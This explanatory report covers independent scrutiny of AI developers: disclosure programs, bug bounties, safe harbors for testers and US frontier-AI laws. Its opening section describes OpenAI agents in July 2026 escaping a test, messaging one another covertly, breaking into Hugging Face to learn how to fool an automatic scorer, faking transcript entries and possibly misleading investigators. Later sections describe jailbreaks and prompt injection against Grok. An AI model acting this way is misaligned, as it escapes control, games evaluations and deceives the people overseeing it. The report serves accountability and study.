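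The attack ended on 13 July, but it is less clear when OpenAI found out. In its announcement, OpenAI credits its security team with discovering the activity internally but gives no date. Forlini cites a Reuters report that OpenAI found out only after Hugging Face went public, and that staff began to see signs of the escape over the weekend of 18 and 19 July.

OpenAI then invited two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. The three had about 1,300 transcripts of the models' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the models had sent one another. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

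Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents (separate running copies of the models) had found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of those 700 were copies of the unreleased model. They also revised OpenAI's July explanation that the models broke in to get the test's solutions. The transcripts suggested that the models were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Hugging Face could hardly have discovered this from its own records, which showed the agents' actions but not their reasoning.

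OpenAI supplied all this material, but the investigators could check it for gaps. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they objected that the set was incomplete, OpenAI ran a broader search and supplied 1,196, some of them duplicates. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had sent each one. They estimated that their transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board.

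Their reading of the transcripts is less reliable. Most were too long for three people to read in six days, so they gave much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. Sol made errors that they didn't catch for some time, and they couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them. More than 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that agents had faked, though every fake they found was a small, obvious trial.

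OpenAI also shaped the report. It chose the dates that the investigation covered, agreed in advance to seven questions, one of which it had proposed, and could remove any non-public information. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning and cut some details of how it had trained the unreleased model. The investigators took no fee, but used about $400,000 of free API credits. To their credit, they disclosed that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their drafting choices, though they stand by their conclusions.

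The agreement excluded several questions that a regulator would probably want answered, including whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how well it had investigated itself, and how training had produced the behavior. It also excluded the period after 13 July, when agents compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems, and earlier episodes in which models set up unauthorized message boards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes some of what happened in those periods, but its source is OpenAI's own report. Wijk and colleagues did not see that report before publication, and checking it was outside their remit. The Decoder reported in July that METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst.

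### Employees and leaked documents

The OpenAI researchers who spoke to Wijk and colleagues had the company's permission. Other employees leak documents, speak publicly after leaving, or file formal complaints with regulators. They can reveal what a company knew and decided, which tests can't establish and users' chat logs almost never show.

In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. It permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children. If a tester posing as a child had drawn out such a conversation, Meta could have called it a malfunction, but the document showed that staff, including lawyers, had approved the rule. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages an error, and said it had removed them after Reuters asked about them, but declined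 to provide the new version. Outsiders couldn't learn from the leak how many children had had such conversations, because that information was in Meta's logs.

The other case concerns agreements that keep employees quiet. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticize the company, and never to mention the promise. If they refused, they could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, had refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he hadn't known about the threat to take back equity. Piper then published company documents that contained such terms and were signed by senior executives, including Altman. OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the promises.

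Two months later the Washington Post obtained a letter about whistleblowers' complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI responded that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures. The letter is weaker evidence than the signed documents because it shows only what the whistleblowers alleged.

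Even after a company lifts a ban on criticism, confidentiality agreements can still stop employees from sharing test results, designs and internal messages, and the company may fire or sue someone who breaks one. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that such agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies. They added that whistleblower protections mostly cover illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. Newer American and European laws protect some reports of such risks.

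Under these agreements, a worried employee may describe a failed safety test but refuse to hand over the results. The employee may also insist on anonymity, which makes it hard for readers to judge how much the person knew. Reporters look for a second source, but two employees who read the same internal message count as only one. A regulator that receives a formal complaint may be able to demand the documents, but usually examines them in private.

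## How can an outsider report a flaw, and is it legal to look for one?

Suppose the researcher who found the dangerous painkiller advice wants the developer to fix it. Posting the flaw on social media would warn some users but give the company no time to act. Reporting it privately would give the company time, but the company might do nothing. People who find security holes in ordinary software have faced this choice for about thirty years, and many now follow a routine called coordinated disclosure.

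The finder tells the company privately and agrees to keep quiet for a set period, often 90 days. The company fixes the bug and sends customers an update, and then the finder publishes the details. The deadline gives the company a reason to act, because the details will come out whether or not it has fixed the bug. If the same bug affects many companies' products, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can alert them all before anyone publishes. Many companies also pay outsiders for valid reports through bug bounties.

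AI companies have adopted this routine only in part. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that build AI products. About 40% ran a bug bounty, but 36% gave outsiders no public way to report anything, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Even when a channel exists, a private report may not lead to a fix. The paper describes a team that told the makers of several commercial language systems that a single invisible character could disrupt their models. Most of the companies didn't fix the problem at the time.

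### A standard flaw report

In 2025, 34 researchers and lawyers, including Longpre and Klyman, proposed adapting the routine for reporting software flaws to AI. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, they said flaws went unreported because of a weak reporting culture, too few reporting channels and a lack of legal protection for testers. They wanted testers to file standard reports, developers to run broad disclosure programs and protect testers who follow the rules, and a new center to send reports to every affected company.

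Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, list what a report should contain: the system, the time, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it, the policy it violates, and tags that help the company decide what to fix first. If the flaw is a bad answer, the report should also give its frequency. A report on the painkiller advice might look like this, with invented details throughout:

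| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | ExampleChat 4, free version, web app, default settings, used from Ohio |
| Date of tests | 2 to 4 November 2026 |
| Flaw | Tells some users with a fever that doubling the dose of a common painkiller is safe |
| Expected behavior | Gives the dose on the label and suggests asking a pharmacist |
| Policy violated | The company's rule against dangerous medical advice |
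| Steps to reproduce | Ask each of the 500 attached questions once, in a new conversation |
| Frequency | 10 of 100 questions that mention alcohol; 0 of 400 that don't |
| Possible harm | Liver damage; no known victims |
| Could someone exploit it on purpose? | Unlikely |
| Other systems | A rival's chatbot gave the same advice for 4 of the 100 alcohol questions |
| Publication | Planned for 90 days after this report |

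The frequency field saves the company a lot of work because it shows that the problem is with questions about alcohol. With only 100 such questions, the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 18%.

The entry about the rival's chatbot would matter most to the proposed Disclosure Coordination Center. AI systems often share flaws because developers use similar methods and data. In 2023, for example, Andy Zou and colleagues found that strings of near-gibberish developed on open-weight models could also get some harmful answers from ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. The center would send a report to all the affected developers and to the companies that host the models or build apps on them. It would also set the publication date for sensitive flaws and decide whether to grant requests for more time.

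Each developer would provide a page where testers could report flaws anonymously and then discuss the fix with staff. The program would cover safety as well as security. The developer would promise not to sue unless it had evidence that a tester had broken the program's rules, so testers wouldn't have to prove good intentions first.

The proposal has led to a working tool. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The systems' forms had between seven and 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

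Longpre and colleagues' own form, FLARE-AI, has six required fields and up to 30 in total. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already hurt anyone, whether someone could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involves sexual images of children. The form doesn't accept reports about such images, since even possessing the evidence can be a crime, and directs reporters to specialized authorities instead. They can download any other report or send it to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once. The form does part of the proposed center's job, but it can't make a developer answer. Longpre and colleagues had not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

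### Why AI flaws fit the software model badly

Many software bugs appear every time someone repeats the same steps, but the flaw in the sample report appears in only one answer out of ten. An engineer who tries ten of the alcohol questions has a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) of getting only safe answers and closing the report as a false alarm. A company can avoid this by running more trials, but it must decide how common a flaw has to be before it counts. OpenAI's safety bounty pays for attacks that hijack its AI agents only if the attacks work at least half the time. Applied to medical advice, that threshold would exclude the painkiller flaw, even though one bad answer in ten could hurt many people.

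Repairs are equally hard to confirm. Suppose the company says it has fixed the flaw, and the researcher then gets 30 safe answers in a row. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be 10%, the same as before. The company may also have replaced the model in the meantime.

The company may not accept that a bad answer is a flaw. Programmers can usually say what their software was meant to do, but nobody has written down the correct answer to every question a chatbot might receive. Piao and colleagues counted how many companies' disclosure policies accept reports of different AI flaws. Every policy that mentioned access to another customer's data accepted reports of it, and nine of ten accepted reports about extracting the model itself. Only three of 11 policies accepted reports of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, and one of seven accepted reports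 of false statements. The travel company Skyscanner described some of these problems as "acceptable behavior from LLM models".

Companies are therefore most willing to accept reports of AI flaws that resemble old security holes or threaten their own property. This makes some sense, because a security team knows how to verify a data leak but may know nothing about medicine. But most of the public incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to these companies involved harmful content, which many of the programs exclude.

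A reported flaw may have no complete fix. Google warned in its policy that stopping jailbreaks entirely "may be completely infeasible", and OpenAI excluded some problems from its policy because they "cannot be fixed directly". A developer can retrain the model or add a filter, but this usually makes the bad answer rarer without eliminating it, and may make the model refuse reasonable questions.

A 90-day deadline makes less sense when no repair is coming. Publishing the painkiller finding would do little harm and might protect someone, but publishing a method for getting weapons advice from several chatbots could help attackers for as long as the method worked. Many cases fall between these. The OECD's *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026), an AI-written entry in its incident monitor, describes a flaw found by the security firm Adversa AI. Encrypted instructions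 hidden in a web page could make xAI's chatbot Grok leak a user's name, location and chat history. The flaw was public but still unpatched in August 2026, so attackers could try it, though users could also take precautions.

### What the large developers accept

Four of the largest developers handle the two kinds of report as follows:

| Developer | Where to report a harmful answer | What it pays for | Top reward for AI flaws |
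|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Web form | Hijacked agents, leaked company secrets, ways around account bans; in a private program, jailbreaks for biological threats | $50,000 |
| Anthropic | Email | Security holes; for accepted applicants, jailbreaks for biological threats | $35,000 |
| Google | Feedback button in the product | Security holes and some kinds of abuse in AI products | $30,000 with bonuses |
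| xAI | Email | Security holes | $20,000 |

The researcher with the painkiller report can send it to any of the four but probably won't be paid. When OpenAI (2026) opened its public safety bounty in March, it excluded jailbreaks and answers that break its content rules without demonstrable harm. It will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Liver damage might count as direct harm, but there may be no discrete fix for an unreliable model.

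The large rewards are for universal jailbreaks, single techniques that work on many different harmful requests. In 2026, OpenAI raised its top payment for a universal jailbreak involving biological threats from $25,000 to $50,000.

Google's terms are similar. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that researchers had already earned more than $430,000 for flaws in Google's AI products, but that the new program excluded jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment problems. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, Google thinks a bounty is the wrong format for content problems and prefers reports made inside the product. Google may well be right about bounties, since anyone can produce a bad answer in an afternoon and a company could receive more claims than it could review. But users can't easily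 attach 500 questions or discuss a publication date through a feedback button.

xAI set out its rules in a contact file with an expiry date of June 2026. Jailbreaks and other model safety problems go to a separate address from security bugs, which earn between $250 and $20,000 depending on their impact. The terms also limit what a participant can recover from xAI in damages to $200. Meta runs a bounty as well, and Piao and colleagues counted it among the nine companies most open to AI reports in 2025. It excluded problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced", which rules out many bad answers.

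Anthropic makes the most specific promises. Under its May 2026 policy, it acknowledges reports within three business days and tries to keep the reporter informed. But these promises apply only to its security program, which excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and false statements. Anthropic asks people to report those separately by email, but the May policy and its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) give different addresses for such reports.

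Limits on publication are stricter than in much of the software world. In its security policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for its written confirmation, with no deadline for giving it. Participants in its paid jailbreak program sign a non-disclosure agreement and, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, need the company's consent to reveal even a jailbreak it has already fixed. Secrecy makes sense while a technique for getting help with biological weapons still works, but after the fix it mostly hides how well the safeguards performed. A tester who wants to keep the right to publish may do better to stay out of the paid program.

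### Can a company ban or sue a tester?

The more immediate danger is a ban. The terms of use of leading chatbots forbid attempts to get around their safeguards, but many safety tests involve such attempts. The proposal *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. The artist Reid Southen, a co-author, had shown that Midjourney's image generator could closely copy film stills. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or refund, which cost him hundreds of dollars.

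A banned researcher can also lose the tool they need for all their other work. Longpre et al. describe fellow researchers who, fearing a ban, chose milder topics or shared findings only with close contacts. This evidence is informal and leaves out anyone the terms had scared off completely. Some companies make exceptions. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* cites a clause in the company's AI rules that allows educational and scientific uses, and the Knight First Amendment Institute notes that Cohere, a Canadian developer, permitted deliberate attacks on its API if testers disclosed their findings appropriately.

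Testers may be more afraid of prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. It punishes anyone who accesses a computer "without authorization" or "exceeds authorized access", and it lets companies sue. For years researchers worried that breaking a website's terms would count as exceeding authorized access. If it did, registering ChatGPT accounts for invented 13-year-olds, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate did, could be a federal crime.

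Two rulings reduced that risk. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to create fake profiles on job sites to test for discrimination. A federal court in Washington held that doing so would not be a crime under the Act, even if it broke a public website's terms. Other courts don't have to follow that decision, but the Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly a year later. *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned a police officer who took money to look up a license plate in a database he was allowed to use, though not for that purpose. The Court held that people exceed authorized access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they misuse information they are allowed to see.

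In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer did not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by misusing a database he was allowed to search. A paying customer who asks a chatbot a forbidden question looks much more like that officer than like someone who breaks into a computer. But the Court left open whether a contract alone can put part of a system off limits, and no one knows how a judge would treat a jailbreak, which defeats a safeguard but may not open any new part of the computer. A tester who returns under a new account after a ban takes a larger legal risk. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company had violated the Act by continuing to use Facebook after Facebook told it in writing to stop.

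In 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy that "good-faith security research should not be charged" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing. It also covers only security research, and a chatbot's bad medical advice may not count as a security flaw. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, which runs bounty programs for other organizations, said the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for clearer guidance on AI.

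Copyright law adds another uncertainty. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The Library of Congress grants exemptions every three years on the Copyright Office's advice, and one already covers good-faith security research. AI researchers asked for another exemption to cover tests for bias and other harmful behavior, and the chairman of the Senate intelligence committee supported extending protection to AI safety research.

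In October 2024, the Copyright Office advised against exempting this research from Section 1201. It accepted that the research mattered but concluded that the researchers' problems came mainly from the platforms' control over accounts, which an exemption wouldn't change. This suggests that copyright law is a smaller obstacle than the terms of use. The current exemptions run until October 2027, so researchers can try again in the next round.

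Companies can also sue for breach of contract. In 2023 X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had published reports on hate speech on the site. X accused the group of copying posts automatically, which the site's terms forbade, and of using another organization's login to get data about the site. It blamed the reports for tens of millions of dollars in lost advertising. A federal judge in California dismissed *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its criticism. X appealed.

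X's case failed largely because it sought compensation for the effects of the group's speech without showing that the speech was false. The judge did not give researchers a general right to ignore terms of use, and a company that sued over the cost of extra computing or a broken safeguard might do better. Even a weak case can take months and cost a small nonprofit a lot in legal fees.

AI developers have so far rarely taken testers to court, but they have made arguments that could be used against them. When the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI told the court that the newspaper had obtained some of its evidence by hacking ChatGPT. OpenAI made this claim in its defense and didn't sue the newspaper for hacking. A careful tester might still take it as a warning, because a developer could also call prompts designed to expose a flaw hacking.

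### Safe harbors

In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies commit to a legal and a technical safe harbor. Under the legal safe harbor, a company would treat good-faith testing as authorized access, waive the terms that forbid it and agree not to bring claims under Section 1201. It would also speak up for the researcher if someone else sued. Under the technical safe harbor, which is meant to protect researchers' accounts, the company would offer access through an independent review of their plans, let them appeal suspensions and restore accounts it had closed by mistake.

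In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid other people's data, and keep the details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could not be the sole judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith, because a promise it can withdraw whenever it dislikes the result gives little protection. Anthropic still reserves that judgment for itself in its May 2026 policy.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal, according to Stanford HAI. After reading a draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues found the limits of that promise unclear. Piao and colleagues found some form of safe harbor in 67% of policies that discuss AI, compared with 18% of those that don't. But many of these safe harbors cover only security research.

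On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched a standard version that any of its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, not to take legal action, to grant limited exemptions from its terms and to support researchers if third parties sue them. Under HackerOne's guidelines, if the company and the researcher disagree about what counts as good faith, they are supposed to consult common practice in the field rather than let either side decide alone. The company can't withdraw the protection retroactively.

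Each company has to opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbor, whereas the older one for software research is on by default in new programs. HackerOne named no adopters in its announcement, although participating companies can display a badge on their program page. Anthropic uses HackerOne, but the field for the AI safe harbor was empty in its policy record of 7 May 2026. The field for the older safe harbor was empty too, so the blank doesn't necessarily mean Anthropic refused. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI responded when CyberScoop asked for comment at the launch.

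A company can also adopt the promise without changing its list of permitted tests, so a program that excludes harmful answers may still exclude them. The promise applies only to systems the company owns or controls, so if the painkiller chatbot is a pharmacy's app built on OpenAI's model, the tester would need promises from both companies.

A company's promise to testers cannot bind a prosecutor. Some tests are illegal whatever the tester's purpose, including, in some places, generating certain sexual images. Longpre and colleagues therefore ask governments for clear guidance and, where appropriate, legal protection for this kind of testing. Companies that refuse to make any promise presumably have the most to hide, and a statute could also protect people who test them.

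Developers' main objection is that people who want to misuse a chatbot would pose as researchers. A fraudster could claim to be testing the chatbot's defenses while collecting scam messages. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection depends on what people do, and that anyone who breaks the law or keeps a flaw secret to exploit it would lose the protection. This answer is convincing for lawsuits, because the company would find out how someone had behaved before deciding whether to sue. It could still sue the fraudster, who can't show that they reported anything.

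It works less well for account bans. If someone asks a chatbot fifty questions about growing a dangerous virus, the company has to decide within minutes whether to cut them off and can't wait for a report that may arrive in three months. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities and nonprofits approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for their conduct. That would probably keep out most impostors, but it would also favor people with the right employer. Their alternative, an appeals process, would help an honest tester who had been banned, but only after the ban had interrupted their work. The objection is weak for ordinary tests such as the painkiller questions, because the answers would be no use to a criminal.

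## What do American laws require developers to report or have audited?

Developers can choose whether to answer a researcher's flaw report, but three states now require the largest developers to disclose certain information. California passed SB 53 in 2025, and New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026. Illinois lawmakers approved SB 315 in May 2026, by 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists all three as enacted. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would require more of developers than any of these state laws and would override much of what they require.

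### The three state laws

The state laws apply to companies that train a "frontier model", meaning one whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. That is roughly what 8,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do in a year. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
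|---|---|---|---|
| Who has most of the duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The same | The same |
| What they publish | A safety framework; a report on each new model | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
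| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Safety staff; an anonymous internal channel | None in the act; general labor law applies | Safety staff; an anonymous internal channel; wider cover under the state's general whistleblower law |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
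| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

The largest developers were already publishing safety frameworks and system cards, but a state can now fine a company for breaking its own framework. In its report on a new model, a company must summarize its tests for catastrophic risk and describe how far outside evaluators took part. It can use its usual system card as this report.

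The requirements in the three laws depend on the term "catastrophic risk", which each defines in nearly the same way. It means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

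The incidents that companies have to report are almost as rare. California and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" as a theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, a loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, by OpenAI models that had escaped a test, shows how narrow the definition of a reportable incident is. Nobody was hurt, and there is no sign that the damage came near $1 billion. OpenAI would have had to report the episode only if the models' conduct counted as deceiving the company, which lawyers could dispute at length. The deadline matters less than the definition in this case. If OpenAI's staff first saw signs of the escape on 18 July, a 72-hour limit would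 have expired on 21 July, the day the company disclosed the episode publicly anyway, and California's limit would have expired in early August.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require an outside audit of frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which replaced the bill's entire text, sets out the audit rules. The Senate adopted two later amendments with it, so details of the final act may differ.

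From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it becomes large enough to qualify, a developer has to hire a third-party auditor every year. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result. The state doesn't license or approve auditors.

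The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the act. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can forbid copying or even note-taking. The act mentions materials but not staff or systems, so an auditor who wanted to interview the safety team would have to argue that the right to materials covers interviews too. Chiodo's complaint that a million documents are useless without people to ask applies here.

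The auditor then writes a report stating whether the developer has "substantially complied". The report must describe any material deviation and the reason for it, recommend improvements, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority. The lead auditor signs the report, which must also list the auditors, their conflicts of interest, their methods and the kind of information they saw.

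The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report on its website within 30 days of receiving it. It can redact what it must to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the material. It also has to keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

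The company decides what to redact. The text gives the emergency management agency and the attorney general a right to see only the redacted report, so they may start with much the same document as the public. The attorney general could presumably get the rest through a lawsuit, but would first need some reason to suspect that the missing passages mattered.

### Following a framework and having a good one

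Suppose a developer promises in its framework to ask every new model 100 questions about growing dangerous viruses, and to hold back any model that gives useful answers to more than half of them. If an auditor confirms that staff asked the questions before release and scored the answers honestly, and that the model gave 40 useful answers, the company has complied. The Illinois audit doesn't assess whether 100 questions are enough, or whether a model that answers 40 of them usefully is safe to sell.

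The audit covers all the duties in the act's main section, so the auditor checks whether the company kept its own promises and whether its framework deals with ten listed topics, such as cybersecurity and the risks of using a model inside the company. But the act doesn't define what level of risk is too high or name a test that every company has to run.

Illinois can fine a company for breaking its own framework, which gives developers an incentive to promise little. A developer with strict, specific limits takes on more legal risk than one that promises to "consider appropriate mitigations". The act partly offsets this incentive, since a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, and critics can compare frameworks across companies. I still expect lawyers to prefer the vaguer wording.

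Other proposals deal with the auditors. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have required AI auditors to enroll in a public state register and let anyone report an auditor's misconduct. California's SB 813 began as a plan for the state to designate private bodies that would set standards for AI models and certify the models that met them. In that version, a certificate gave the developer a defense against some injury lawsuits, so the certifier's quality would have mattered a great deal to anyone who was hurt. Virginia's HB 797 is more cautious and concerns a study of whether to license such bodies.

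### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would require both reporting and audits. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a broad discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft also covered matters such as workforce development and AI literacy, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). In July, they introduced its part on frontier models as this separate bill, with two more sponsors from each party, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

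The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers by money as well as computing power, counting the previous 36 months:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a framework; register; have a yearly compliance audit |
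| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) |

Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it. The bill counts spending, so it would cover a well-funded laboratory that has hardly begun to sell anything, which the states' $500 million revenue test misses. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models could fall below the thresholds, and only Congress could lower the thresholds to cover them again.

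The yearly compliance audit closely resembles the Illinois one but gives the auditor a right of access to staff and systems as well as documents. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company couldn't pass the audit with a framework that promises almost nothing. When a company redacts a published report, it would have to send the Under Secretary the full version.

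The IVO's harder job is to judge whether a very large developer's precautions are good enough. Under the bill, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $200 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $10 trillion. The expected cost is $100 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. If the chance is 3%, the expected cost is $300 billion and the model fails. Nobody can currently measure such a probability well enough to tell 1% from 3%. The standard also lets benefits to customers offset deaths among people who never used the product. Outsiders raise the same consent problem about company testing.

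Each IVO would propose its own methods when it applied for a license, and the Under Secretary would have to find them adequate. The IVO would report at least every six months, sending each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time so that the developer couldn't soften the government's copy. The developer would have 14 days to describe its fixes, and the IVO would have another seven to judge whether they were enough. Within 30 days of getting the report, the developer would publish a redacted version. Federal or participating state officials, but not members of the public, could ask the Under Secretary to review the redactions if they thought the developer had removed too much.

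The bill fines developers up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to file a report, but not for leaving a weakness unfixed or disagreeing with the IVO's advice, although the Under Secretary's rules might make some corrections compulsory. An IVO has good reason to be strict, because it could lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a proper remedy. But the bill makes IVOs immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone can prove willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Few firms would take the work if one mistake could bankrupt them, but the immunity also removes the pressure that lawsuits put on financial auditors.

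If an IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then restrict or suspend the model's development, sale or internal use. A provisional order would need only a preliminary finding and would last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making a new finding each time. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Courts could not block a provisional order before the final one, except on constitutional claims. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. No other federal official, including the President, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

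The bill is far from becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it went to two House committees on 23 July, with no later action recorded by early September. Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor, wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing models after the Hugging Face break-in. In mid-September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor. On 19 November, three other House members published an outline of a competing measure, which Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes as sweeping and bipartisan.

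### Should federal law override the states?

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose information about catastrophic risk, undergo outside audits of it, or report incidents. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. States could still pass general laws, protect children, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, and set rules for their own purchases.

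The July bill's override of state laws is narrower than the June draft's, but it could last longer. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described an override that would have expired after three years, whereas the July bill sets no end date. Federal frameworks and compliance audits would begin a year after enactment, and IVO assessments a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO with capacity for a client. The override has no such delay, so California could lose the power to enforce its framework rules months before any federal ones replaced them. Courts might also have to decide whether "new" duties include those in existing laws.

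The three state laws on frontier safety share a threshold, a definition of catastrophe and most of their wording, and a company that met the Illinois rules would already meet most of the requirements of the other two. Developers' usual argument for overriding state laws, that fifty sets of rules would be unworkable, is therefore weak for now on frontier safety. It would become stronger if other states demanded different tests or separate audits of the same company.

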